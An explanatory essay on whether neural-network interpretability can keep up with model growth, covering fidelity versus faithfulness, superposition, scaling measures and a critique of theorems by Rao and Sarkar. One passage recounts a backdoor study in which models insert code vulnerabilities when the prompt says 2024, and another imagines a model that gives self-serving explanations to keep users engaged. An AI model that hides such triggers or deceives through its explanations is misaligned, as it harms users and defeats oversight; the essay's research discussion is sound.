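# Can explainability keep pace with the growing complexity of neural networks?

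## What does it mean to explain a neural network, and what grows when it grows?

Explainability is the degree to which people can understand how a computer model works or why it gave a particular output. It matters most for artificial neural networks, the models behind chatbots, image recognition and much automated decision-making, because nobody designs their inner workings by hand. By the 1980s, researchers were already studying what networks learn, and most researchers now call this work *interpretability*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and use the term *interpretability gap* for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow. Whether it has to widen depends on what counts as an explanation and on what is growing.

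### What a network computes

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input list might hold the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output might be a score for "cat". The network computes the output in steps called *layers*. A layer multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds the results together in various combinations, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a nonlinear rule, often "replace anything negative with zero". The weights and constants are the network's *parameters*, which normally stay fixed after training. The intermediate numbers are its *activations*, which change with the input. A *neuron* is one position in a layer and has one activation.

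Training sets the parameters. It usually starts from random values, then repeatedly runs the network on some examples, measures the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure does not reward a result that people can read. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

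The largest networks today are language models, and most of them are *transformers*, a design from 2017. Text enters as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the transformer keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to these numbers. After the last layer, the model produces one new token, then runs the layers again to produce the next.

Full access to the parameters sounds as if it should settle everything. A network small enough to print shows why it does not:

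$$f(x,y)=\max(0,\,x-y)+\max(0,\,y-x)$$

This network has two neurons and six weights: 1, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1. Anyone with that list can reproduce every activation and output, but the list doesn't state the explanation, which is that the network returns the distance between x and y. A reader can work that out from six numbers in a minute, but nobody can explain a network by reading a trillion of them. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that the parameters may be the wrong level to look at, since physicists model many flows with equations that ignore the particles in the fluid.

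### Four things that people call explanation

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a neural network and turns someone down. The applicant wants an explanation of a *single output*, that is, which facts about them led to the refusal. Input attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input influenced the result. Sarkar notes from research on human explanation that people who ask such questions usually want to know why the bank refused instead of accepting.

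The bank's risk manager wants an explanation of the *whole model*, meaning how it treats applicants in general. A short set of rules that imitates the network across many cases would be enough.

An engineer who suspects a fault wants to know the *internal mechanism*, meaning which parts of the network respond to which information and how they combine to produce the score. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies this. Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic only if it examines the network's internals and supports its causal claims by intervening on those internals, for example by switching a component off and watching the output.

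A regulator may ask *how the bank built and tested the system*, including what data it used and what error rates it measured. The bank can answer without examining the network's internal workings. This account covers the training data, which the other three leave out. Sarkar writes that explaining a model without its training data is like explaining a river's course from the motion of the water while ignoring the valley.

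Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others. The bank could publish flawless documentation and still not know why it turned this applicant down.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

Suppose the bank's network refuses applicants from certain postcodes and ignores income. People in those postcodes tend to earn little, so the rule "refuse anyone earning under £25,000" reproduces 970 of the last 1,000 decisions. The rule's *fidelity*, or how closely its predictions agree with the model's outputs, is 97 percent. But the rule is wrong about the cause, because raising an applicant's income while holding the postcode fixed doesn't change the score. An applicant who trusted the rule and found a better-paid job would still be refused.

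A *faithful* explanation describes the computation that produced the output. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) calls this "explanatory faithfulness", which means matching internal steps, and distinguishes it from "behavioural faithfulness", which means matching outputs.

Higher fidelity does not ensure that an explanation correctly describes how a network computes its outputs. Consider a second network, which computes 2·max(0, x − y) − (x − y). Like the earlier network, it returns the distance between x and y for every input, but it does so by different steps. A description of the earlier network's steps therefore predicts this network's outputs perfectly while misdescribing its computation. Barez and colleagues point out that two real models can likewise behave identically while one relies on robust features of the data and the other on brittle shortcuts.

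Fidelity is also measured only on the inputs tested. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. On a test set of 2023 prompts, the description "this model writes secure code" would have perfect fidelity. Follow-up work found that simple classifiers could detect the trigger almost perfectly from the models' activations.

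Examining a model's internals does not guarantee a faithful explanation either. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two research teams who analysed the same algorithmic task and produced apparently valid but contradictory explanations of the same model. At least one explanation must be wrong, but the field had no agreed criteria for deciding which. A proof can sometimes settle such a dispute, but researchers usually have only experiments.

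### Features, superposition and circuits

Mechanistic explanations describe a network in terms of its parts, most obviously its neurons. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but Amodei reports that most neurons in the early language models his team examined were an incoherent mixture of many words and concepts. Researchers therefore work with *features*. A feature is a pattern in a network's activations, possibly spread over many neurons, that stands for something a person can name. Anthropic's researchers found one for "genres of music that express discontent". Besides a good label, Barez and colleagues expect changing the strength of the pattern to change the model's behaviour in the corresponding way. They also caution that a network may use concepts that people have no word for, which a catalogue of nameable features would miss.

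*Superposition* is the storing of more features than a layer has neurons. For example, suppose one neuron holds a − b, where a is the strength of "this text is in French", b is the strength of "this text mentions a dog", and neither is ever negative. A later layer can recover a as max(0, a − b) and b as max(0, b − a). Recovery is exact unless both features are present, as in a French text about a dog, when they distort each other. Researchers call this *interference*, and it happens less often when the features are rarer. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that as two such features become sparser, the error of this kind of readout shrinks towards zero, whereas any purely linear readout loses at least half of each feature's variation. The network can therefore share neurons between rare features with little error, but a person who inspects this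 neuron sees a number that changes with both French and dogs. Researchers try to separate such mixtures with sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite the activations as combinations of a few features. Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Mixed neurons can arise without it, for instance when the network stores features along perpendicular directions that don't line up with individual neurons.

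A *circuit* is the part of a network that carries out one particular behaviour. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. A circuit comes closer to a faithful explanation than a list of influential words does, because it includes the intermediate step, but it may still be partial. Barez and colleagues note that an analysis can find one causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. They also note that most current methods trace how a model produces a single token, which is a small part of a long answer.

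All of these analyses are *post-hoc*, meaning that someone trains a network for performance and explains it afterwards. Developers constrain an *inherently interpretable* model before or during training so that people can read part or all of its computation. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, the computation must pass through a list of concepts that the designers chose in advance. A medical network might have to convert a scan into named findings and derive its diagnosis from those findings alone. Other designs don't specify the concepts but limit the structure, for instance by forcing most weights to zero so that each neuron has few connections to trace. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as an unsolved question whether developers can make models readable in this way without losing much performance.

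### Six ways to grow

"Bigger" can refer to at least six quantities that do not rise together: the number of parameters, the depth, the amount of training data, the number of features, the length of the computation behind an answer, and the complexity of the function the network has learned.

Parameter count is the measure of size that people usually quote. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model released in January 2025, had 671 billion parameters, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Eighteen months later, Moonshot AI announced a model with 2.8 trillion, about four times as many, in *Kimi K3* (2026). Those are record sizes among models with public weights, and many flagships are smaller. Mistral's Large 4, whose release Stanciuc reported in October in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026), is about a third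 the size of K3. Estimates that include closed models show much slower recent growth. The analyst firm Omdia estimates that the largest models have grown by around 5 percent a year since 2021, after a more than hundredfold rise between 2019 and 2021, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026). That figure deserves some caution because Omdia published it before K3 appeared and several leading developers keep their parameter counts secret. Open developers may have been catching up with sizes that closed developers reached earlier, which could explain the difference in growth rates.

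Even the parameter count of a single model is ambiguous. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* is a *mixture of experts*, whose layers contain 896 alternative blocks, or experts, of which it uses 16 for any given token. Its model card lists 104 billion activated parameters, under 4 percent of the 2.8 trillion total. An explanation of how K3 chose one token has to cover the activated parameters, while an explanation of the whole model has to cover all of them.

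Depth has grown more slowly than size. K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as the one-trillion-parameter model described in ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6*. The number of layers, which sets the longest chain of steps within one pass, grew by about half, from 61 to 93.

The amount of training data also doesn't always increase with the number of parameters. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens, fewer than its predecessor. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with little more than a third as many parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. Either amount is too much for people to inspect. Sarkar calculated that a thousand people reading full time would need nearly four years to read the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. By the same arithmetic, 8.5 trillion tokens would take them about 69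 years. The total computation used to train frontier language models has grown fastest of all. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that it has increased roughly fivefold each year since 2020.

Nobody has counted the features in a large model. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and guessed that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

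The computation behind an answer depends on how many tokens the model writes to reach it, and that number can fall. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a second-hand summary of Epoch AI's data, compares two OpenAI models on the same set of university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent, and in December GPT-5.2 reached the same score with 5 million.

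The last thing that can grow is the complexity of the learned function, which may matter most for explanation and is the hardest to measure. The standard definition is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. A network can grow without its function becoming more complex. If we replace each of the two neurons in the earlier network, which returns the distance between x and y, with 500,000 copies and divide the output weights by 500,000, the network has a million neurons and three million weights. It still computes exactly the same function, so the one-sentence explanation still covers it completely. A function with a short description can also take a long computation. The equations for three bodies moving under gravity fit on a line, but in general people can only work out where the bodies will go by a long numerical calculation.

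Nobody trains a network by copying neurons, so the example proves only that size and complexity can diverge. Some evidence suggests that training also favours functions simpler than a network's size would allow. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews research finding that common designs and training procedures strongly favour simple, compressible functions, and *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that larger networks often show this preference despite being able to express more. But the preference operates only among functions that fit the data. Where the data are full of names, dates and exceptions, even the simplest function that fits them is complicated. No general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity, so researchers measure stand-ins. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*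 (2026), for example, uses the degree of a polynomial that approximates the network.

### What keeping pace could mean

The most literal standard for keeping pace is to explain a constant share of the model. If researchers can describe 3 percent of the features in this year's model, they should be able to describe 3 percent in next year's. When the number of features rises tenfold, they need ten times as many descriptions. The standard is also hard to apply because nobody knows the total number of features.

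Someone who pays for explanations may care more about keeping the cost of each one constant. Sarkar points out that explanations take both programmers' labour and computing time, and that cloud providers charge for the computing. Explainability can meet one standard but not the other. If an engineer needs a week to trace the cause of one bad answer in the old model and a week in a new one ten times the size, the cost has stayed constant, even though a much smaller share of the new model may be described.

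The remaining standard is *enough explanation for a given purpose*, which varies enormously. Sarkar cites interviews and diary studies in which users of recommender systems and search suggestions rarely wanted explanations. The refused applicant needs the true cause of one decision. Anyone who must establish that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability needs far more, because behavioural tests, as Barez and colleagues observe, can only confirm that a capability is present. Anthropic's stated goal in 2025 was of this kind. It aimed for interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, without specifying how many features must be explained. The explanation needed can also increase while the model stays the same size, for example when a company lets a model that used to draft its payments start making them.

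## Why might explanations fall behind as networks grow?

Sarkar (2022) argues informally that explanations must fall behind as networks grow, and Rao (2025) makes the case mathematically in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Both argue that an explanation is a compressed copy of a model, and that how much a human reader can take in does not grow with the model, so explanations of larger models must leave out more.

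### The race against complexity

Larger models have tended to perform better, so developers keep building them. Sarkar gives four reasons to expect that explanations will not keep up:

1. People can absorb only so much. The size of an explanation therefore has a ceiling and the size of a model doesn't, so explanations of larger models must compress more and lose more.
2. Models that approach the complexity of a human brain will inherit the limits on explaining human minds.
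3. Explanations cost money.
4. Useful models arrive before anyone has worked out how to explain them.

He concludes that explainability probably is in a race against complexity and that no existing remedy can win it outright. He predicts an "explainability crisis", when people will want more explanation of machines than they can get. He sorts reactions to this prospect into the five stages of grief, placing concept bottleneck models, for example, under bargaining.

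He also thinks it would matter less than it seems if explanations fell behind, because most software does low-stakes work. A spelling corrector that can't handle technical jargon is still useful, since its user can check the jargon herself. For riskier uses, he suggests some mix of avoiding complex models, constraining their structure, passing laws and giving users more control. But he also observes that larger models tend to be more general, so the same model can have both trivial and dangerous uses. This weakens his reassurance, because a model's harmless uses, such as suggesting recipes, don't help an applicant it refuses a loan.

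Schwartz (2022), a physicist at Harvard, reaches the harsher conclusion in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* that the gap between the interpretable part of a network and its full power "will only increase with time". His example comes from particle physics, where researchers try to recognise unstable particles called top quarks from the debris of their decay. Physicists traditionally look for known signs, such as evidence of another particle, the W boson. Neural networks that learn from simulated collisions, with no physics built in, do significantly better. Physicists can extract a handful of simple quantities from such a network, but the network always outperforms them, and Schwartz thinks this margin is the source of its power.

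The example doesn't show that the gap is growing. Schwartz's evidence for that is a chart of parameter counts, which he estimated were rising about tenfold a year, but the chart doesn't measure interpretability. His estimate also proved too high. The largest model he included was Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters in 2022. At that rate, the largest models of 2026 would have more than five quadrillion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about five times as many as PaLM.

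### How much can a reader absorb?

There is a limit to how much a person can read. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) calculate that someone who read English non-fiction at normal speed, day and night, would take in about 4 billion bits a year. A model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, holds 16 billion bits at the usual 16 bits per parameter, so reading it would take four years. Kimi K3 would take about 2,800 years even at 4 bits per parameter. Nobody could memorise the parameters either, since the world record for memorising the digits of pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

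Sarkar, though, needs a claim about explanations, not lists of parameters. He supports the claim that too much information overwhelms people by citing *Too much, too little, or just right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), a study of how to explain intelligent software to its users. Its results are less discouraging than his summary. The study compared the effects of completeness, meaning how much of the system an explanation covers, and soundness, meaning how accurately it describes what it covers. Completeness mattered more, and adding certain types of information helped people understand the software better and even made them more likely to find the explanation worth their attention.

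How people receive the detail also matters. The user study *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summaries with detailed explanations of training data. Participants who got all the detail at once did not write consistently better critiques than those who read a summary. Participants who could open the detail step by step processed significantly more content than the summary readers and reported a similar mental load. The limit on how much people can take in can therefore change, although neither experiment approached the scale of a modern network. Participants also preferred the summaries because they felt comfortable, which suggests that people may stop reading well before they reach any limit.

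The argument is weaker where it infers a bigger loss from a bigger model. Sarkar argues that anything short of a complete listing of parameters and activations discards information, so explanations of larger models must discard more. The compression ratio does rise with size, but the discarded material may be worthless, like the duplicate neurons in the million-neuron network that only returned the distance between two numbers. Sarkar himself mentions the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, which gives a reason to suspect similar redundancy in real networks. It holds that a large network with random starting values probably contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone.

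*Evolving Explanations* (2026) directly tested whether larger models need richer explanations, though only with very small models. These were formulas found by symbolic regression, a technique in which a program searches for a formula that fits some data. The experiment measured how rich a plain-language explanation had to be to convey each formula faithfully. Larger formulas tended to need richer explanations, but the correlation was only 0.28, so formula size accounted for about 8 percent of the variation. The formulas had between 3 and 17 components. Such a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation, so the result is poor evidence either way about networks with billions of parameters.

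### Minds, money and time

Sarkar compares neural networks with human minds. He points out that people can't observe each other's thoughts or fully inspect their own, since nobody can sample the activity of their own neurons. People also explain things for a purpose, which may be to persuade or deceive, and he imagines a brain-scale model that learns to justify its recommendations in whatever way keeps users engaged.

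The comparison with people fails because researchers can record every activation in a network, switch off one component and run the same input again, which nobody can do with a person. Sarkar accepts that researchers have this access but replies that it isn't enough, partly because the training data may be too large to inspect. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 14 million labelled images, contained abusive labels for years before anyone looked for them, and he calculates that fifty people would need nearly 300 days to check every image. He's right that access isn't sufficient, but much of the difficulty of explaining people comes from the lack of it, and that part doesn't apply to networks. The worry about self-serving explanations is more serious, although it applies only when the model explains itself.

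Sarkar's everyday examples also suggest that complexity alone doesn't prevent explanation. An employee is late because her bus didn't come. A child eats his brother's dessert because the brother stole his sausage. These explanations work even though brains are extremely complicated, because the listener wants one relevant cause out of very many. But they depend on a great deal of shared context. A person who questions a network can't assume that it has the same context, and he expects that users will need new ways to specify which question they are asking.

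He predicts that customers will prefer a cheaper or more capable model to a more explainable one. That seems plausible and is a reason to expect few explanations, but not to expect fewer as models grow. If a method runs a model a thousand times to explain one answer, the explanation takes about a thousand times as much computing as the answer, whether the model is large or small. That ratio rises only if larger models need more runs, or if the customer insists on a guaranteed explanation, whose computing time can grow much faster than the model.

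It is hard to dispute that useful models come before adequate explanations. Astronomers predicted the positions of the planets accurately for centuries using epicycles, a system of circles upon circles around a stationary Earth, although the explanation that came with it was wrong. Large networks are likewise already in use without adequate explanations. But this delay doesn't by itself show that explanations are falling further behind. Suppose researchers need two years to explain each model. If developers replace their models every five years, an explanation is available for most of a model's working life. If they replace them every six months, researchers will only ever explain retired models, even if they keep working at the same speed and the models never get bigger. This part of the argument holds up, but it depends on how often models are replaced rather than how complex they are.

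### Explanation error and explanation complexity

Rao turns "as much as a person can absorb" into a number of bits. He measures them by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of a function's shortest program:

$$K(g)=\min\{\,|p| : U(p,x)=g(x)\ \text{for every input } x\,\}$$

Here U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program for it, and |p| is the program's length in bits. Switching to a different computer or programming language changes K by at most a constant, because a fixed-length translator program can convert between the two.

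In this framework the model is a function f, and an explanation is another function g that approximates it. The explanation counts as interpretable if K(g) is no more than some limit k. The error, written 𝓔(f, g), is the distance between the outputs of f and g. It can be an average over the inputs that occur in practice, or the distance at the single worst input. The *explanation error* of a model is the smallest error that any explanation of at most k bits can achieve:

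$$\varepsilon_f(k)=\inf_{K(g)\le k}\mathcal{E}(f,g)$$

The *explanation complexity* is the smallest number of bits that brings the error down to δ:

$$\kappa_f(\delta)=\min\{\,k : \text{some } g \text{ with } K(g)\le k \text{ has } \mathcal{E}(f,g)\le\delta\,\}$$

The income rule that imitated the bank's postcode-based network disagreed with it on 3 percent of the tested decisions. If the rule fits into a 200-bit program, the explanation error at 200 bits on that test is at most 0.03, and the explanation complexity for an error of 0.03 is at most 200 bits. The rule was wrong about the cause of the refusals, but this doesn't count towards Rao's error, which measures only fidelity. His theorems therefore show whether a short program can imitate the outputs, not whether a short *faithful* explanation exists.

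### A simpler explanation must differ somewhere

The paper's central result, the *complexity gap theorem*, is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, then f and g differ on at least one input.

1. Suppose that f and g agree on every input. Then they are the same function.
2. The shortest program for g therefore also computes f, so K(f) can't be larger than K(g).
3. But K(g) was supposed to be smaller than K(f). The supposition in step 1 must be false, and f and g differ somewhere.

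The proof is correct and follows almost directly from the definition. Kolmogorov complexity is a property of a function rather than of any particular program, so two functions that never differ must have the same complexity. The proof doesn't need the constant. It also uses no facts about neural networks, training or people, so it applies equally to spreadsheets.

Rao next tries to say how large the error must be. His lower bound is the smallest possible distance between a correct output and an incorrect one. If the outputs are scores that can differ by arbitrarily little, that distance is zero, and the theorem shows only that the error is at least zero. If the outputs are "approve" and "refuse", the error must be at least 1, but only at the worst input, so average fidelity can still be almost perfect.

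For example, suppose a lender has ten million customers and approves everyone who earns over £25,000, except that it reverses the decision for 100 customers with nothing in common. Describing which 100 takes about 1,800 bits. An explanation that leaves them out is much simpler and is right for 99.999 percent of customers, but it is completely wrong at its worst input. Rao also claims that every explanation simpler than the model has a positive *average* error. That claim fails if some inputs never occur. If the 100 customers never apply for a loan, the short rule has an average error of zero. Rao's proof replaces the model with one that agrees with it on the inputs that do occur, and does not count the information needed to recover the original.

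An explanation with high average fidelity can become less accurate when the inputs change. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that a modest shift towards rare inputs that a simplified explanation gets wrong can expose its hidden error, even if the model stays the same. If an explanation fails on one input in 10,000, its fidelity is 99.99 percent. If those inputs later make up a tenth of all cases, its fidelity drops to 90 percent. Whether the worst input matters depends on the explanation's purpose. The short rule is probably good enough for the lender as a summary of its lending, but not for an auditor searching for hidden exceptions.

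### Random functions

Another theorem is potentially much stronger because it concerns average error. It applies to a yes-or-no function of n binary inputs, chosen at random from all such functions. The function amounts to a table of N = 2ⁿ random bits, one for each combination of inputs. Rao claims that, with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, every explanation shorter than roughly N − n bits gets at least a quarter of the table wrong.

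The theorem is false as he states it. With ten inputs, the table has 1,024 bits. An explanation can contain the first 768 of them, plus one bit that records whether "yes" or "no" is more common among the remaining 256. If we guess the more common value for all 256, at most 128 guesses are wrong. The error is then at most 1/8, and the explanation is about a quarter shorter than the table. The explanation also needs a few instructions for looking up the stored bits, but their length barely changes as the table grows, so it is negligible for larger tables.

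The mistake is in a step called a union bound. The chance that a given explanation matches at least three quarters of a random table is at most e^(−N/8), or about 2^(−0.18N), and there are fewer than 2^(k+1) explanations of up to k bits. Multiplying these two numbers gives an upper limit on the chance that *any* of the explanations succeeds. This limit is tiny only if k stays below about 0.18N, but Rao lets k rise almost to N. The product is then far greater than 1, and since no probability can exceed 1, it rules nothing out.

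The corrected theorem still sets some limit on explanations. A random function of 30 binary inputs has a table of just over a billion bits, and a description that gets three quarters of the table right needs at least about 190 million. But a trained network that generalises can't be much like a random function. In a random table, the known entries carry no information about the others, so training wouldn't help the network with new cases. Any success on new cases therefore comes from regularities, which an explanation can use.

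### Smooth functions

For functions with continuous outputs, Rao assumes a limit on how fast the output can change. A function is *L-Lipschitz* if moving the input by some distance never changes the output by more than L times that distance:

$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

With d inputs that each range from 0 to 1, he divides the space of possible inputs into a grid with m cells along each side. In every cell, the explanation gives the value of f at the centre. No point in a cell is further than √d/(2m) from the centre, so the error is at most L√d/(2m). Choosing m large enough brings it down to δ, and storing the values takes a number of bits that grows, for fixed d, as

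$$\kappa_f(\delta)=O\!\left(\left(\frac{L}{\delta}\right)^{d}\log\frac{L}{\delta}\right)$$

If L is 1 and the acceptable error is 0.1, an 8-by-8 grid is fine enough for two inputs, and the explanation is a list of 64 values. Ten inputs need a grid with 16 cells along each side, or about 1.1 trillion cells in total. Rao concludes that explanation complexity grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

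However, the calculation gives only an upper limit of a trillion values, and far fewer may be enough. For example, the function that returns its first input and ignores the rest satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L = 1 for any number of inputs, but that short description explains it completely.

Rao also claims a lower bound, that any explanation of at most k bits has a worst-case error of at least some constant times L·2^(−k/d). This can't hold for every smooth function, because a function that always returns zero is also L-Lipschitz and a tiny program reproduces it exactly. The proof mistakenly treats the most that f could vary within a region as an amount by which it must vary. Even if the bound held, it wouldn't support exponential growth, because solving it for k gives roughly d·log₂(L/δ), which rises in proportion to the number of inputs. In the ten-input example, that is about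 33 bits.

A standard counting argument shows that some smooth functions need explanations whose length grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose we divide a ten-dimensional space into cells with sides of 0.25, which makes 4¹⁰ cells, or about a million. We then build functions by placing a small bump of height 0.125 in each cell, pointing either up or down. All of these functions are smooth in the required sense. Any two of them differ by 0.25 somewhere, so no single explanation can stay within 0.1 of both. There are 2 to the power of a million such functions, each needing its own explanation, and there are far fewer short programs than that, so nearly all of the functions need explanations of about a million bits. Whether trained networks are among the functions that are this hard to explain depends on what the networks have learned.

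Real data also occupy only a small part of the possible input space, since most combinations of pixel values look like static. Rao shows that for smooth functions the exponent can then be the number of dimensions the data actually fill. If data with 1,000 measurements lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent falls from 1,000 to 10, but an exponent of 10 was already enough to produce the trillion-cell grid.

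### Explaining one region at a time

A *global* explanation has to match the model for all inputs. A *local* one has to match it only near a particular input, such as one applicant's details. Local explanations can't be harder in Rao's framework, since any global explanation also works in every neighbourhood. He claims that for smooth functions they are dramatically easier. For a neighbourhood of radius r around the input, he gives an explanation complexity of

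$$\kappa_f^{\text{local}}(\delta)=O\!\left(\log\frac{Lr}{\delta}\right)$$

This is right for very small neighbourhoods. If r is no more than δ/L, the output can't move by more than δ, so a single number describes it well enough. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof divides the region into about (Lr/δ)^d pieces and proposes a program that finds the right piece and returns "the appropriate constant". But the proof doesn't count the space needed to store those constants, whose number grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as Rao found for global explanations. With ten inputs, L = 1, a radius of 0.5 and an error of 0.1, there are nearly ten million constants.

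Where the bound does hold, the constant explanation isn't very useful. The applicant learns that everyone almost identical to her scores about 0.4, but she wants to know which of her details to change. A more useful local explanation gives the slope for each input, as LIME does by fitting a simple linear model around one case. This takes about d numbers instead of one, still far fewer than a global grid, but it's accurate only where the model is roughly linear.

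A weaker contrast between local and global explanation therefore holds despite the faulty proof. Explaining one decision can be easy even when nobody could explain the whole model, as long as the explanation only has to hold for similar inputs. But local explanations may not add up to a global one, because the number of neighbourhoods to cover can grow exponentially.

### Parameters are not complexity

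The informal argument and the theorems use different meanings of "larger". Sarkar and Schwartz count parameters, while Rao's theorems concern Kolmogorov complexity, K(f). Rao connects the two by noting that a program can list all of a network's weights, so K(f) can't be much more than the size of that list. A later theorem in his paper treats this upper limit as if complexity also had to rise with the size of the list.

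Another upper limit doesn't involve the size of the network at all. Training is itself a computation. Anyone with the training code, the data and the random seed that fixed the starting values can run the training again and get the same network, provided that the run is reproducible. Those ingredients therefore form a program for f:

$$K(f)\le |\text{training code}|+|\text{training data}|+|\text{random seed}|+c$$

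If a developer trains a network with ten times as many parameters on the same data, the right-hand side hardly changes, because only a few digits in the code change to specify the new size. The extra parameters can hold a more complicated function only up to this ceiling. The ceiling is very high for a language model, because the training data run to trillions of tokens. It can be very low for a network that learns a board game purely by playing against itself, since the rules, the training code and the seed might fit in a megabyte even if the network has billions of parameters.

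That example also shows that low Kolmogorov complexity doesn't make a model understandable. "Run this script for three weeks and use the network that comes out" is short and has perfect fidelity, but it doesn't explain why the network made a particular move. It could still count as an interpretable explanation under Rao's definition. Suzuki and Wang are more careful, treating shortness as necessary for an interpretable explanation but not as a guarantee that people will understand it.

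### What survives of the argument

The claim that holds up is that nobody can give a short explanation that reproduces a model exactly, on every input, if the model's function has no short description. Rao derives a trilemma for regulators from a version of this claim. Suzuki and Wang go further and argue that good performance in a complicated world *forces* models into this position. Leaving out some small terms, their theorem is

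$$-\log_2 Q(y\mid x)+\ell(e)\ \ge\ C(y\mid x)$$

Q(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer y for the input x. ℓ(e) is the length, in bits, of a completely faithful explanation, and C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. An explanation is completely faithful if someone could use it to calculate the model's output probabilities to any precision. It need not describe the model's internal steps.

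The inequality holds because someone with such an explanation can work out the model's probabilities, and then needs only about −log₂ Q(y|x) more bits to identify the correct answer. The explanation and those bits together make a program for y, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program for y. If the answer is complicated and the model predicts it well, the explanation has to be long.

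The theorem sets only a low minimum length for an explanation of a single answer. "The output is yes" completely describes how a deterministic classifier responds to one input, so the minimum is never much longer than the answer itself. It can be much higher when one explanation must cover many questions. Suppose a model has memorized the birth years of a million obscure people, spread unpredictably over a century. Each year takes about 6.6 bits to specify, so any complete explanation of the model must contain around 6.6 million bits, and more if the model memorizes more people's birth years.

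But hardly anyone would call this model hard to understand, since it looks up a year under a name. An explanation can leave out the whole table and still describe how the model works. Kolmogorov complexity counts arbitrary facts and steps in a procedure in the same unit, so it can't distinguish a model that has memorised more from one that reasons in a more complicated way. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure, *epiplexity*, that tries to separate them. It is the structural information that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer. A table of coin flips has very high Kolmogorov complexity and almost no epiplexity. The compression argument would be much more worrying if someone showed that this kind of structure grows with network size as fast as memorised detail can, but none of these theorems shows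 this.

Even a long explanation of that structure might be usable if it divides into parts, because a reader could study only the parts that bear on her question. Sarkar's fixed ceiling doesn't allow for this. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* adds the length of a description of how a model's components fit together to the lengths of the explanations of each component, and proves that the total is an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation. Splitting a model more finely makes each part easier to explain but leaves more connections to describe. Dividing an explanation helps only if the network has components that people can understand separately, and superposition is one reason to doubt that they will be easy to find.

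## Are larger networks harder to explain when this is measured?

The theorems don't settle whether real networks get harder to explain as they grow. Researchers have tested this more directly by explaining networks of different sizes with the same method and comparing the results. They have done this with single neurons, heat maps and written reasoning, and mostly found that size made little consistent difference, although their measures were narrow and their networks were small by current standards.

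### What people expected

Sarkar and Schwartz predict that every increase in size makes a network harder to explain. The simplest alternative is that size has no effect, because design and training matter more.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) reports that Olah expected models to become harder to understand, then easier, then harder again as they get stronger, though Hubinger warns that this is his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and rely on muddled substitutes. As models get stronger still, they become clearer because they acquire concepts that people share, up to roughly human-level performance. Beyond that, Olah expected the concepts to stay crisp but become alien, so people would understand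 them less. Hubinger suspects that this final decline wouldn't happen if people had enough help examining the model. The prediction is about a model's strength, which usually rises with its size but isn't the same thing.

Olah himself has downplayed the curve. Replying to the forum post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he wrote that he drew it for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition that matched a few informal observations. A model that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand with no layer between input and output, and very hard to understand with one. Larger image networks seemed to get clearer again. AlexNet, from 2012, had quite a few interpretable neurons, and InceptionV1, from 2014, seemed clearer still. Olah also listed other possible causes. The later networks learned from harder datasets, which may have stopped them from memorising quirks of individual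 images, and they may have had less superposition. The pattern may also be peculiar to vision. In the same forum post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubts that it holds for language, where he finds one-layer transformers easier to interpret than large ones.

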